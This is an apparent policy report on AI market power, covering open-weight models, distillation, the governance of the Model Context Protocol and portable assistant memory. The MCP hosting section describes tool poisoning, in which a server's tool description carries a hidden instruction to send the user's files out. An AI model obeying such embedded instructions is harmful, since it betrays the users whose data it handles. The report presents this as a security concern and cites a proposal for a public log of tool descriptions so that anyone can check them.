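Computing power is the largest obstacle. The few companies that hold most of it have economies of scale, control the software that gets the most out of the chips, and can sell access to everyone else. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who once led IBM's work on Linux, highlights the argument that people have applied the promises of open-source software to AI, which depends on costly resources that a few companies control.

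Free models can make chips more valuable, much as cheap PCs did for Microsoft's operating system. According to 华尔街见闻, Nvidia and AMD published the most new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, with more than 200 each. Many of those models are optimised for the publisher's own chips.

The critique is persuasive about who can build models, but less so about who can use them. A customer who can buy the same model from several hosts can leave one without changing models, which a closed model's customers can't do. The number of companies that host models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Open Future agrees that openness alone won't democratise AI, but argues that any alternative to the large companies must be open, and that public investment in computing should supply part of what else is needed.

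### Whether open weights hold prices down

Anyone who has a model's weights can sell access to it, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. That should also limit what a closed rival can charge customers who would be satisfied with the open model.

OpenRouter's prices moved in this direction in 2026, when the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 28% of the fall, or about 21 cents, to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, 33% to reuse of stored input, and 16% to a larger proportion of cheap input tokens. Openness therefore saved these customers a lot of money, but most of the fall had other causes.

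Closed models also kept much higher prices, earning roughly eight to ten times as much per token as open models, judging by their shares of tokens and spending. Some of that difference comes from the kind of work customers give them. But the gap would have been smaller if open models had effectively capped prices, so many customers evidently don't consider open models good enough for their most valuable tasks. Open models can become more expensive too. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price.

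It is hard to say how well OpenRouter represents the wider market, because it attracts developers who compare models and misses people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from Anthropic under contract. Two other sources show similar growth. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026 on a comparable service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. This was their first majority on that service. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks said in the autumn that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' own adapted models. OpenRouter's total at its busiest was about 36 trillion a day. Lambert, who compiles such figures, still calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

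Developers also find open models harder to deploy. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure, followed closely by security and compliance concerns.

### Who makes the leading open models

Chinese companies now make most of the open models that people use. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ten most used models of any kind handled about 147 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2026, and two versions of V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, handled 91 trillion of them.

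Other hosts can serve the weights of those models, so DeepSeek doesn't control access to them the way OpenAI controls access to GPT-6. But DeepSeek alone decides what the next version will be like and whether to publish it. Many American developers depend on such decisions too. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the US open releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻.

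The lag behind closed models varies from one open release to the next. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
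| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

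An average also hides large differences between tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on a test of everyday programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Franzen reports that it scores 38.1% on a scientific version of the test, against 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that needs routine software could switch to Kimi and hardly notice a difference, but a physics laboratory might get much worse results.

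These results show that openness has some effect. Customers can choose from more developers and hosts than they could in 2024, at much lower prices. But they have not gained influence over what developers do next, because the new leaders are no more answerable to them than the old ones were.

### When a sponsor changes course

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has been available for independent deployment since Moonshot released its weights, so anyone with a copy would keep it even if the Chinese government ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model. Customers of Claude Fable 5 did not have this protection in June 2026.

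Local control matters most to people the large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves using a model small enough to run on a phone where there is no signal. Neither group needs a frontier model or would gain much from a cheaper subscription to one.

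But a published model ages, and its users depend on a sponsor for the next one. Several sponsors have changed their minds:

- OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 and its main successors closed, and released open-weight models again in August 2025.
- Mistral began as a champion of open models, and by 2024 Open Future was listing it among companies that had become steadily less open. It then published Large 4 in 2026.
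- Meta made Llama the best-known open-weight family. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

Each company had business reasons to publish its models. Amazon and Nvidia gain when people run open models on their cloud servers and chips. A smaller developer can use a free model to win attention and then charge for a hosted version. Companies have released some very good models for such reasons, but those reasons can disappear, so further releases are not guaranteed. Of the five tests for keeping control dispersed, open weights do best on whether others could carry on without the main operator, and worst on whether the people affected can remove those who make the decisions.

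### Distillation

Open models may also depend on the closed models they compete with through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A developer might send a closed model half a million programming problems, keep the answers that pass automatic tests, and train its own model to give similar ones. With full access to the stronger model, the developer could also train its model to match the probabilities the stronger one assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone, but customers of a closed model usually see only the text.

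In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard method. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who knew the Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons.

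If the American official is right, closed developers could slow the next generation of competing open models by detecting distillation and cutting it off. According to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic tried something like this. Its policy could secretly worsen its product's answers for users who appeared to be training a competing AI system, so honest researchers could have received bad answers without knowing it. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that it had not told users.

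Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence that open-weight models don't depend completely on closed ones. According to Willison, it scored 55 on one independent index at launch, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Copying those models' answers could hardly have made it better than all three. Moonshot attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, across hundreds of fields. A developer could still teach a model basic skills through distillation and then improve it with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't settle how much Moonshot owes to closed models. The existing weights will keep working regardless, so the dispute is about how quickly better ones would follow if distillation stopped.

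### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open weights is that publishing them is permanent, although this permanence also protects users. If a developer discovers that its closed model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, it can add a filter the same day, close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this to copies of a published model that other people hold. Semafor notes that people who download a model can also remove its guardrails.

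A risk that looks negligible for any one user may not be negligible for a public release, because many more people have access and a catastrophe may need only one of them. Suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. With n users, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 vetted organisations and about 63% for a million unvetted users. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out defenders who would use the same model to prevent attacks.

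Open models already have some of the abilities in question. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95% on an independent test of cybersecurity skills, up from 58% for Kimi K3 three months earlier, according to Franzen. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training to prepare for the open release. This only lowered the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*. A skilled recipient might recover some of the lost ability with further training.

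A few accountable holders might therefore be safer than thousands of anonymous ones, because they could give a new model to defenders first, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. But open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by roughly half a year, so a company that restricts its own model delays wider access by about that long unless open developers restrict theirs too. An American law could not make Moonshot or DeepSeek do so. Half a year is still useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the stronger model has found.

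Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work with the best models and what research is allowed. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when people could openly find and correct mistakes. He proposes a research commons, with public and philanthropic funding, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing and access to the strongest models. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest companies.

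Konwinski makes a better case against private gatekeepers than for publishing every model. Aviation became safer through open investigation of accidents, but regulators can also ground an aircraft, while nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and his commons would not have to publish dangerous weights, since independent scientists could study them in a secure facility.

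The argument for a few accountable holders also has a gap, because today's holders are not very accountable. Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos 5.2 and Moonshot chose to release Kimi, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say in either decision. The great majority of models pose little danger and publishing them has real benefits, so there is little reason to interfere. For the few that could do exceptional harm, an independent body with access to the developer's test results could decide whether to delay publication and for how long. No such body exists, and it would need authority over developers in both the United States and China to be fully effective.

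## The Model Context Protocol: an open agent standard and who can change it

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to connect it to patient records, the appointments calendar and the pharmacy. Until late 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connection for each combination of AI application and service. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to make these connections. Within about a year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it.

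Anyone may implement MCP without paying or asking for permission. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. But two Anthropic employees still have the final say over the specification, and the people who depend on it can't vote them out.

### One request from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes how the protocol divides work among a host, its clients and a set of servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a code editor. Each server is a program that gives access to a service, and the host creates a separate client to exchange messages with each server it connects to. A server can offer tools (actions it carries out on request), resources (data the host can read) and prompts (reusable instructions).

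Suppose someone asks an assistant for two seats together at a theatre on Friday. The theatre runs an MCP server with two tools, find_seats and book_seats, and one resource, a seating plan.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The host adds the list to the text the model reads.
2. The model picks find_seats and fills in the date and the number of seats.
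3. The host checks that the user has allowed this, and the client sends the request.
4. The server searches the theatre's own booking system and returns seats F11 and F12 at £42 each.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which writes an answer for the user.

The request in step 3 would contain these fields under the current version of the protocol, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July:

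| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Protocol-Version | 2026-07-28 | Identifies the version of the rules |
| Mcp-Method | tools/call | Asks the server to run a tool |
| Mcp-Name | find_seats | Names the tool |
| arguments | Friday's date, two seats | Supplies the inputs |
| clientInfo | The assistant's name and version | Identifies the software making the request |

The top three are in the message's headers. An employer could therefore put a gateway between its staff's assistants and the internet, and set it to allow find_seats and block book_seats without reading the message body.

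If the user wants the seats, the model calls book_seats. The server needs confirmation before it charges £84, so it replies that it requires more input. The host asks the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The server doesn't have to store the earlier call, because each request contains everything needed to process it. If the theatre holds the seats for ten minutes, its server can return a hold number for the model to include in its next call.

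None of these messages passes through Anthropic unless the user's assistant is an Anthropic product, so ChatGPT could still find seats at the theatre if Anthropic closed.

### From 1,000 links to 110

Without a common protocol, connecting 10 applications to 100 services takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 custom links. With MCP, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. Adding an eleventh application then takes one more implementation instead of another 100 custom links.

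This helps newcomers most. A small company with a new assistant can connect to existing MCP servers on its first day. Without MCP, it would have had to persuade a hundred services to build integrations for it or build them all itself. SMTP similarly let new mail servers exchange mail with existing ones without a custom integration for each.

The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit, since few applications need every service, and after the 110 implementations are written, each connection still needs a way for the user to log in and grant permission. According to the project's July announcement, developers spend most of their integration time on login and permissions.

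Even so, adoption has been very fast. Developers usually build clients and servers with software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code. Monthly downloads of MCP's kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to almost half a billion in July 2026. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of how many people use the protocol.

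### What services and hosts can still refuse

A service chooses which tools and resources to expose. The theatre could let assistants search for seats but make customers visit its website for refunds. A social network could let an assistant publish posts but not read the user's contacts. Either could charge for access, turn away a particular company's assistant or shut down its server. MCP would not have helped Sun Microsystems in 1998, because Microsoft would still have decided which functions of its servers to offer. The European Commission's orders on Android, by contrast, oblige Google to open named features.

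The host also has power because it decides which servers may connect, enforces the security rules and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only what it needs for its own task. This protects users' privacy from the servers, but it also leaves the conversation with the assistant's owner, so MCP alone doesn't let anyone move it to a rival assistant.

Hosts also choose which services to recommend. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, when Claude's own directory listed just over 75 connectors. A user can often add an unlisted server by entering its address, but most people will probably choose from the list. The protocol lets the theatre build a server that works with Claude, but Claude's users may never see it if it isn't listed.

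### What the foundation controls

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

The AAIF's governing board decides on budgets, investments, member recruitment and the admission of new projects. Each project keeps full control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A board seat therefore doesn't give a company a vote on the MCP specification.

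Those seats are expensive. The table gives the yearly fees for Linux Foundation members, as listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page in December 2026. Non-members pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Membership | Fee | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
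| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May nominate people for committees and join working groups |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote and no board representation |

Gold members get much less influence for their money. In February 2026 the board's chair, David Nalley of AWS, named 18 new gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). At the listed price those 18 would together pay $3.6 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from the eight platinum members. Yet the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists one representative for all gold members, from Shopify.

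Platinum members also dominate the admission of projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants, each appoints one person to a technical committee, and a project needs the votes of more than half the committee before it goes to the board for final approval. The appointees of any five of the eight companies can therefore send a project to the board, and any four can stop it.

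They have let the foundation grow from 49 members to 310 and from three projects to ten in its first year, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AAIF turns one*. Some of the new projects could make users less dependent on the companies that donated them. OpenAI gave the foundation Open Responses, a common format for the requests that applications send to AI models. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that an application written for this format can move, without major changes, between providers that support it. Because OpenAI modelled the format on its own interface, the format also makes it easier for other providers' customers to move to OpenAI.

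By September 2026 the foundation had lowered its entry requirements. It had previously required wide production use, which new projects could hardly show. They can now enter a "Sandbox" stage with working software and a good argument for why people need it, though they get no funding and have twelve months to apply for the next stage. To reach that stage, a project needs contributions from at least two organisations and production use by two unaffiliated ones. In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's technical chief, argues that neutral governance helps a young project but feels adversarial when imposed on an established one. MCP's history supports this. It had no formal governance for its first eight months, and by the time it moved to the foundation, its founders already held powers that a newcomer might not have agreed to give them.

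The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the fees on a web-standards mailing list, calling the foundation "a pay for access model" and asking whether there was room for a royalty-free standards effort to complement it. Cornejo (2025), in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that other standards bodies also charge fees and that the money mostly pays their staff. Somebody has to pay for administration, but the foundation could charge large companies the same amounts and still reserve some board seats for universities and non-profits. Carvalho's objection applies much less to MCP itself than to how the foundation chooses projects and spends money, because a platinum fee doesn't buy a place among the people who decide what the protocol contains.

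### Who controls the specification

Individual maintainers control the specification under rules that the project introduced in July 2025 and has since amended. According to the Model Context Protocol project's governance page, the rules in early December 2026 set three levels of authority. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as one of the software development kits. Core maintainers vote on changes to the specification and can overrule maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision by either group, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. The page uses the half-joking software term "Benevolent Dictator for Life" for the lead's role.

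Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* says that leads hold the role for life and that nobody can work their way up to it. When a lead leaves, any remaining lead picks the successor, and the core maintainers choose only if no lead is left. The core maintainers can also declare a lead unable to continue, and any role can be revoked under the rules for misconduct or long absence, but the rules don't name anyone who could dismiss a lead for making bad decisions.

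The project had two leads and six other core maintainers in December 2026. Its rules don't list their employers, but announcements by the project and the foundation do. The right-hand column shows when a source last confirmed each person's employer, since people change jobs.

| Person | Role | Employer | Confirmed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic | October |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic | On appointment as lead |
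| Peter Alexander | Core | Anthropic | January |
| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic | February |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core | Microsoft | April |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Google | January |
| Clare Liguori | Core | Amazon Web Services | April |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI | April |

Anthropic therefore employs half of the eight, including both people with a veto. The other four work for four different companies, all platinum members of the foundation. Cooper also sits on the foundation's board. Nobody in the group works for a university, a public body or a small business.

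The project appoints people as individuals, so they keep their seats when they change employers. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* mentions that Delimarsky was on MCP's steering committee while working at Microsoft. He later moved to Anthropic, and Soria Parra then made him the second lead, according to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement. Nobody had to approve the shift from Microsoft to Anthropic, because formally neither company had gained or lost a seat.

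### How the rules themselves can change

Only a lead may propose amending the governance rules. The proposal needs a written rationale, a comment period of at least five days, and approval by two thirds of the core maintainers in a recorded vote. LF Projects, the legal entity through which the Linux Foundation hosts MCP, must then approve it.

Leads belong to the core group, so if they vote, six of the eight members must agree, and Anthropic's four employees would need two votes from other companies. If only the six other core maintainers vote, four must agree, and Anthropic's two would also need two more. Either way, three of the four people from Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can block an amendment, but all four together can't propose one, for example to introduce elections.

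A lead who lost a vote could also, in principle, replace the opponents and hold it again, because the leads may remove core maintainers and appoint others directly. Doing this openly would cause an uproar, and LF Projects could still refuse to approve the result. The strongest check on the leads is therefore the approval of an organisation whose customers include their employer, and nobody has tested how firmly it would use that power.

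Soria Parra wrote these amendment rules himself and submitted them on 5 December 2025, four days before the donation. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) says that only leads may propose amendments so that the rules don't change constantly. It rejects elections for new leads as potentially slow and disruptive. It also rejects a 30-day comment period as excessive, because five days is enough to include a regular meeting.

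The donation changed little in this arrangement. Anthropic announced that the governance model would "remain unchanged", and Soria Parra said four months later that "little has actually changed", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Anthropic's employees kept their powers, but the company can no longer close the project or rewrite its rules by an ordinary business decision, because LF Projects has to approve changes in governance.

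### The defence of this arrangement

MCP's openness protects outsiders. The specification and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The core maintainers may make exceptions only for other open licences, and contributors keep their copyright. No company owns a maintainer's seat, so Anthropic can't remove a maintainer from the project and send a replacement. Under the project's rules, maintainers should also put the project's interests above their employer's.

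Anyone may attend and speak at a working group's meeting, open an issue or comment on a proposed change. Major changes go through a public document called a Specification Enhancement Proposal. To be accepted, a proposal needs the sponsorship of a working group or the core maintainers, and only people with an established record in the project can submit changes to the specification directly, according to the Model Context Protocol project's guide for contributors. Others can write the text and ask a member to submit it.

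The best evidence for the defence is what outsiders have contributed. Earlier versions of MCP began each connection with an opening exchange of messages and then kept a session open, which made it difficult for a large service to spread requests over many machines. The July 2026 version removed both. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) credits Van Gent of Google with leading that proposal. AWS contributed a way to manage long-running tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on an extension that lets a server show a form or chart inside a conversation, partly based on OpenAI's earlier design. Anthropic's leads would be unlikely to have let competitors shape so much of MCP if they were running it mainly for Anthropic's benefit.

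A small group with a final decision-maker can also finish a standard. OSI's committees gave every interested party a way to obstruct, and their protocols lost to one that a few people had already got working. MCP has needed big changes to its security rules in a short time, and a vote among hundreds of member companies would probably have taken longer.

### Where the defence falls short

A lead maintainer's judgement is hard to separate from their employment. Suppose the other core maintainers wanted to require every host to accept any server its user chooses, while Anthropic preferred to vet servers for Claude. A lead who sincerely agreed with Anthropic could veto the change and would only have to explain why in public. MCP gives outsiders plenty of what Hirschman called voice but no vote, so a critic could reply at length but would have no further recourse.

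Whoever can change a specification has considerable power, even if they never abuse it. Developers whose servers relied on the old sessions had to rewrite part of their code after July. The same release discouraged the use of three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. That notice period helps, but a large company can keep up with rapid changes far more easily than the theatre's one part-time programmer.

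MCP's governance page compares its hierarchy to that of the programming language Python, but the comparison is a little out of date. Python's inventor, Guido van Rossum, was its "benevolent dictator for life" until 2018, when he gave up the role after an exhausting argument about a small addition to the language. Python's core developers then chose to elect a council of five. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and the developers can remove the council by a vote of no confidence. Python has continued to publish new versions on schedule, which is some evidence that elections need not be as disruptive as Soria Parra feared.

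MCP could adopt those two rules without giving board members or governments control over technical questions, but a lead would have to propose the change.

### Whether a fork would discipline the leads

Anyone dissatisfied with MCP's leads may fork the specification. Two forks of well-known programs show what forking can accomplish, though companies made both in response to new licences rather than governance disputes.

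Redis is a database that keeps data in memory so programs can reach it quickly. In March 2024 the company behind it put new versions under licences that restricted cloud providers' ability to sell Redis as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last openly licensed version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several experienced Redis developers moved to Valkey. Existing applications could use it with little or no change, and the cloud providers soon sold it to their customers. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again, probably in part because it had lost customers and developers.

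OpenTofu, a fork of HashiCorp's Terraform, had less effect on the company behind the original software. Terraform sets up cloud servers from written instructions. In August 2023 HashiCorp adopted a licence that barred competitors from building rival products on new versions. Companies whose businesses depended on Terraform created OpenTofu, which joined the Linux Foundation the following month and had a stable version by January 2024. HashiCorp kept the new licence, which was still in place when IBM bought the company in 2025. HashiCorp had also changed the terms of its online registry to allow people to use the add-ons there only with Terraform, so OpenTofu needed its own registry.

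Both forks gave users an alternative, and Valkey also seems to have changed the original owner's behaviour. They succeeded because rich or strongly motivated companies paid for the engineers. Those companies could also adopt a fork on their own. A cloud provider could replace Redis with Valkey on its own machines without needing anyone else to switch at the same time.

A protocol is harder to fork, because both ends of a connection have to support the new version. In the earlier example of 10 applications and 100 services, suppose five of the applications and 40 of the services move to a fork. If nobody supports both versions, 5 × 40 = 200 pairings work under the fork and 5 × 60 = 300 under the original, so half of the 1,000 possible connections are lost. Developers could avoid this by supporting both, but they would have to write two implementations, which would reduce the saving that made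 the protocol attractive.

The threat to fork is still credible when it comes from companies like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which run some of the most popular hosts. If all three backed a fork, most services would soon support it, and Anthropic's Claude would have to follow or lose access to them. The leads therefore have a strong reason to keep those three companies reasonably content, which may explain why the companies' proposals have done well. A hospital or a small theatre can't make a credible threat, so it benefits from the right to fork only when its interests match those of a large company willing to act.

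Users of MCP also have an alternative to forking it. A service can offer an ordinary programming interface, and agents can run command-line programs, which take typed commands. At the foundation's roundtable in April 2026, the maintainers responded to the claim that such agents make MCP unnecessary. They said that command-line programs suit a developer who is watching the agent work, while MCP suits companies that want to identify agents and restrict what they can do. Cooper did not expect one protocol to cover every case. MCP's leads can impose less on developers who can easily do without it.

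### Where the servers run

Even a perfectly governed protocol could end up running on one company's machines, much as most popular domains now use outside providers for their email. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) looked for this kind of concentration among MCP servers reachable over the internet.

He took addresses from two public lists. The official MCP registry had 29 suitable servers, and he tried them all. He took another 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts MCP servers, choosing 50 popular ones, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 that few people used. Only 76 of the 179 addresses accepted a connection, so a long list of servers is weak evidence of a large working system.

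Sohail then looked up which company's network each of the 76 belonged to. Cloudflare had 65 of them, or 85.5%. Google, AWS and one other network had three each, and Microsoft and another network had one each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.736, about four times the US threshold of 0.18 for a highly concentrated market.

Most of that figure comes from how he chose the sample. All 56 of the Smithery servers that answered were on Smithery's own hosting platform, and none of the 20 from the official registry were. Sohail acknowledges that trying 150 addresses from Smithery and only 29 from the registry inflates the platform's share. He doesn't recalculate the index to correct for this, but readers can do so from his counts.

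If all 56 Smithery servers are on Cloudflare's network, then nine of the other 20 are also on Cloudflare, three networks have three each, and two networks have one each. The index for those 20 is (9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 20² = 110 ÷ 400 = 0.275, or about 0.28. This is the lowest value his totals allow, because if some Smithery servers were on another network, more of the other 20 would have to be on Cloudflare, which would raise the index.

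With equal numbers of addresses from each list, the index would fall in between. At the response rate Sohail found, 29 addresses from Smithery would have produced about 11 working servers. Cloudflare would then host 20 of 31, and the index would be about 0.45. All three versions are above the threshold, so hosting is probably concentrated, but the degree is very uncertain because the index ranges from 0.28 to 0.74. Twenty servers are also too few for a precise estimate.

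The figures have other weaknesses. Many websites put Cloudflare's network in front of machines they rent elsewhere, and a network address doesn't reveal this. Sohail counted a server with a million users the same as one with ten, and he couldn't see companies' private servers. He dates the measurements to June 2025, but the official registry didn't open to the public until that September, so the measurements are probably more recent than he says.

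Concentrated hosting would matter most during a failure, because a serious fault at Cloudflare could cut assistants off from many services at once, whichever company made the assistant. Hosting so many servers gives Cloudflare no more influence over the specification than any other large user has. A service that owns its domain name can move its server to another host and keep the address. Smithery's customers are less free to leave because their servers have addresses under Smithery's hosting domain, and a developer who moves must give every user a new address.

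Sohail also found that most servers are difficult to inspect before a user connects to them. This matters because a model reads each tool's description as part of its input. A malicious server could describe its tool as a weather forecast and add an instruction to send the user's files to the server, an attack known as tool poisoning. Of the 56 Smithery servers, 53 required a login before they would list their tools, compared with 10 of the other 20. Logins that keep strangers out also block security scanners. Sohail's scanner could check only seven servers, and it found no problems with them.

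At present, the host makes most of the decisions about which unfamiliar servers are safe. A company as large as OpenAI or Google can test servers and keep a directory of approved ones, but a small developer would find this difficult. Sohail suggests a public, tamper-evident log in which servers would record their tool descriptions, so that anyone could check them without an account. A small developer could then screen a server itself instead of relying on a larger competitor's list.

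## Portable AI memory: taking conversations and context to another assistant

MCP lets any assistant use a theatre's booking server, but the company that runs the assistant keeps the record of the conversation and may also hold years of notes about the user. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) reports that ChatGPT began to carry facts from one conversation to the next in February 2024, Gemini a year later, and Claude in September 2025. People who change assistants can now lose those remembered facts as well as their old chats.

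Users can already move some of this context. Claude and Gemini can both import memories from rival assistants, and at least four groups have proposed common formats. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion promised in December 2026 to make context portable, but their promise allows them to exclude conversation histories and memories.

### What an assistant keeps about its user

Suppose a wedding caterer has used the same assistant for two years. By now it holds several kinds of context:

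| Kind of context | Example | How well it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 900 conversations about menus, staff and suppliers | She can usually download them, but only some rivals accept the file |
| Saved facts | She works in Leeds and never cooks with nuts | Easily, as a short list |
| Inferred profile | She likes blunt answers and tends to underprice large events | Only if the old assistant writes it out |
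| Files | Price lists and past contracts | Easily, if she kept her own copies |
| Instructions | A rule to give quantities in grams, and a saved routine for writing quotes | Plain text moves easily, but a routine that relies on one company's tools may not |

The inferred profile is the hardest to inspect because the software derived it from her conversations. Some of it may exist only as patterns in old chats that the assistant searches when needed.

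If the caterer moves to another assistant without this context, her switching cost is the work of explaining her business again and the worse answers she gets until she has finished.

### Why context feeds on itself

Tim O'Reilly expects competition between AI companies to shift from models to context. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) explain how a company could then build a lasting lead through a "context flywheel". Each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's results, better results attract more users, and more users supply more data.

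The loop has a personal effect and a collective one. The caterer's history makes the assistant more useful to her, while millions of other people's conversations help the company improve the product for everyone. Portability weakens only the personal effect, because if she takes her memories to a small rival, the old company still has whatever it learned from everybody else.

Companies can strengthen the personal effect by keeping what they know about a user to themselves. Moure and colleagues report that Meta personalised its chatbot with people's Facebook and Instagram history but didn't give outside developers access to the same profile. As of August 2025, OpenAI didn't let developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent.

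One of their own examples shows that a newcomer can still succeed. Cursor, an AI code editor, went from no revenue to more than $100 million a year in 18 months while competing with companies that had far more user data. A programmer's most useful context is the code itself, which is usually in files that any editor can open. The flywheel is probably strongest where the useful context exists only on the provider's servers.

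Closed models still account for most of the spending on OpenRouter, where developers can easily switch models and bring their own context. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim by TechRound, a British start-up magazine, that an assistant's competitive advantage has never really been the model.

### How much has to transfer

Suppose a rival assistant would be worth 2 units a month more to the caterer than her present one. Over the next 12 months, she would gain 24 units by switching. But she would lose 60 units, in time and worse answers, if she had to rebuild all her context. An import tool reduces that loss by the share of context it transfers.

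| Share transferred | Cost of rebuilding the rest | Net gain from moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | −36 | Stay |
| 50% | 30 | −6 | Stay |
| 60% | 24 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 70% | 18 | +6 | Leave |

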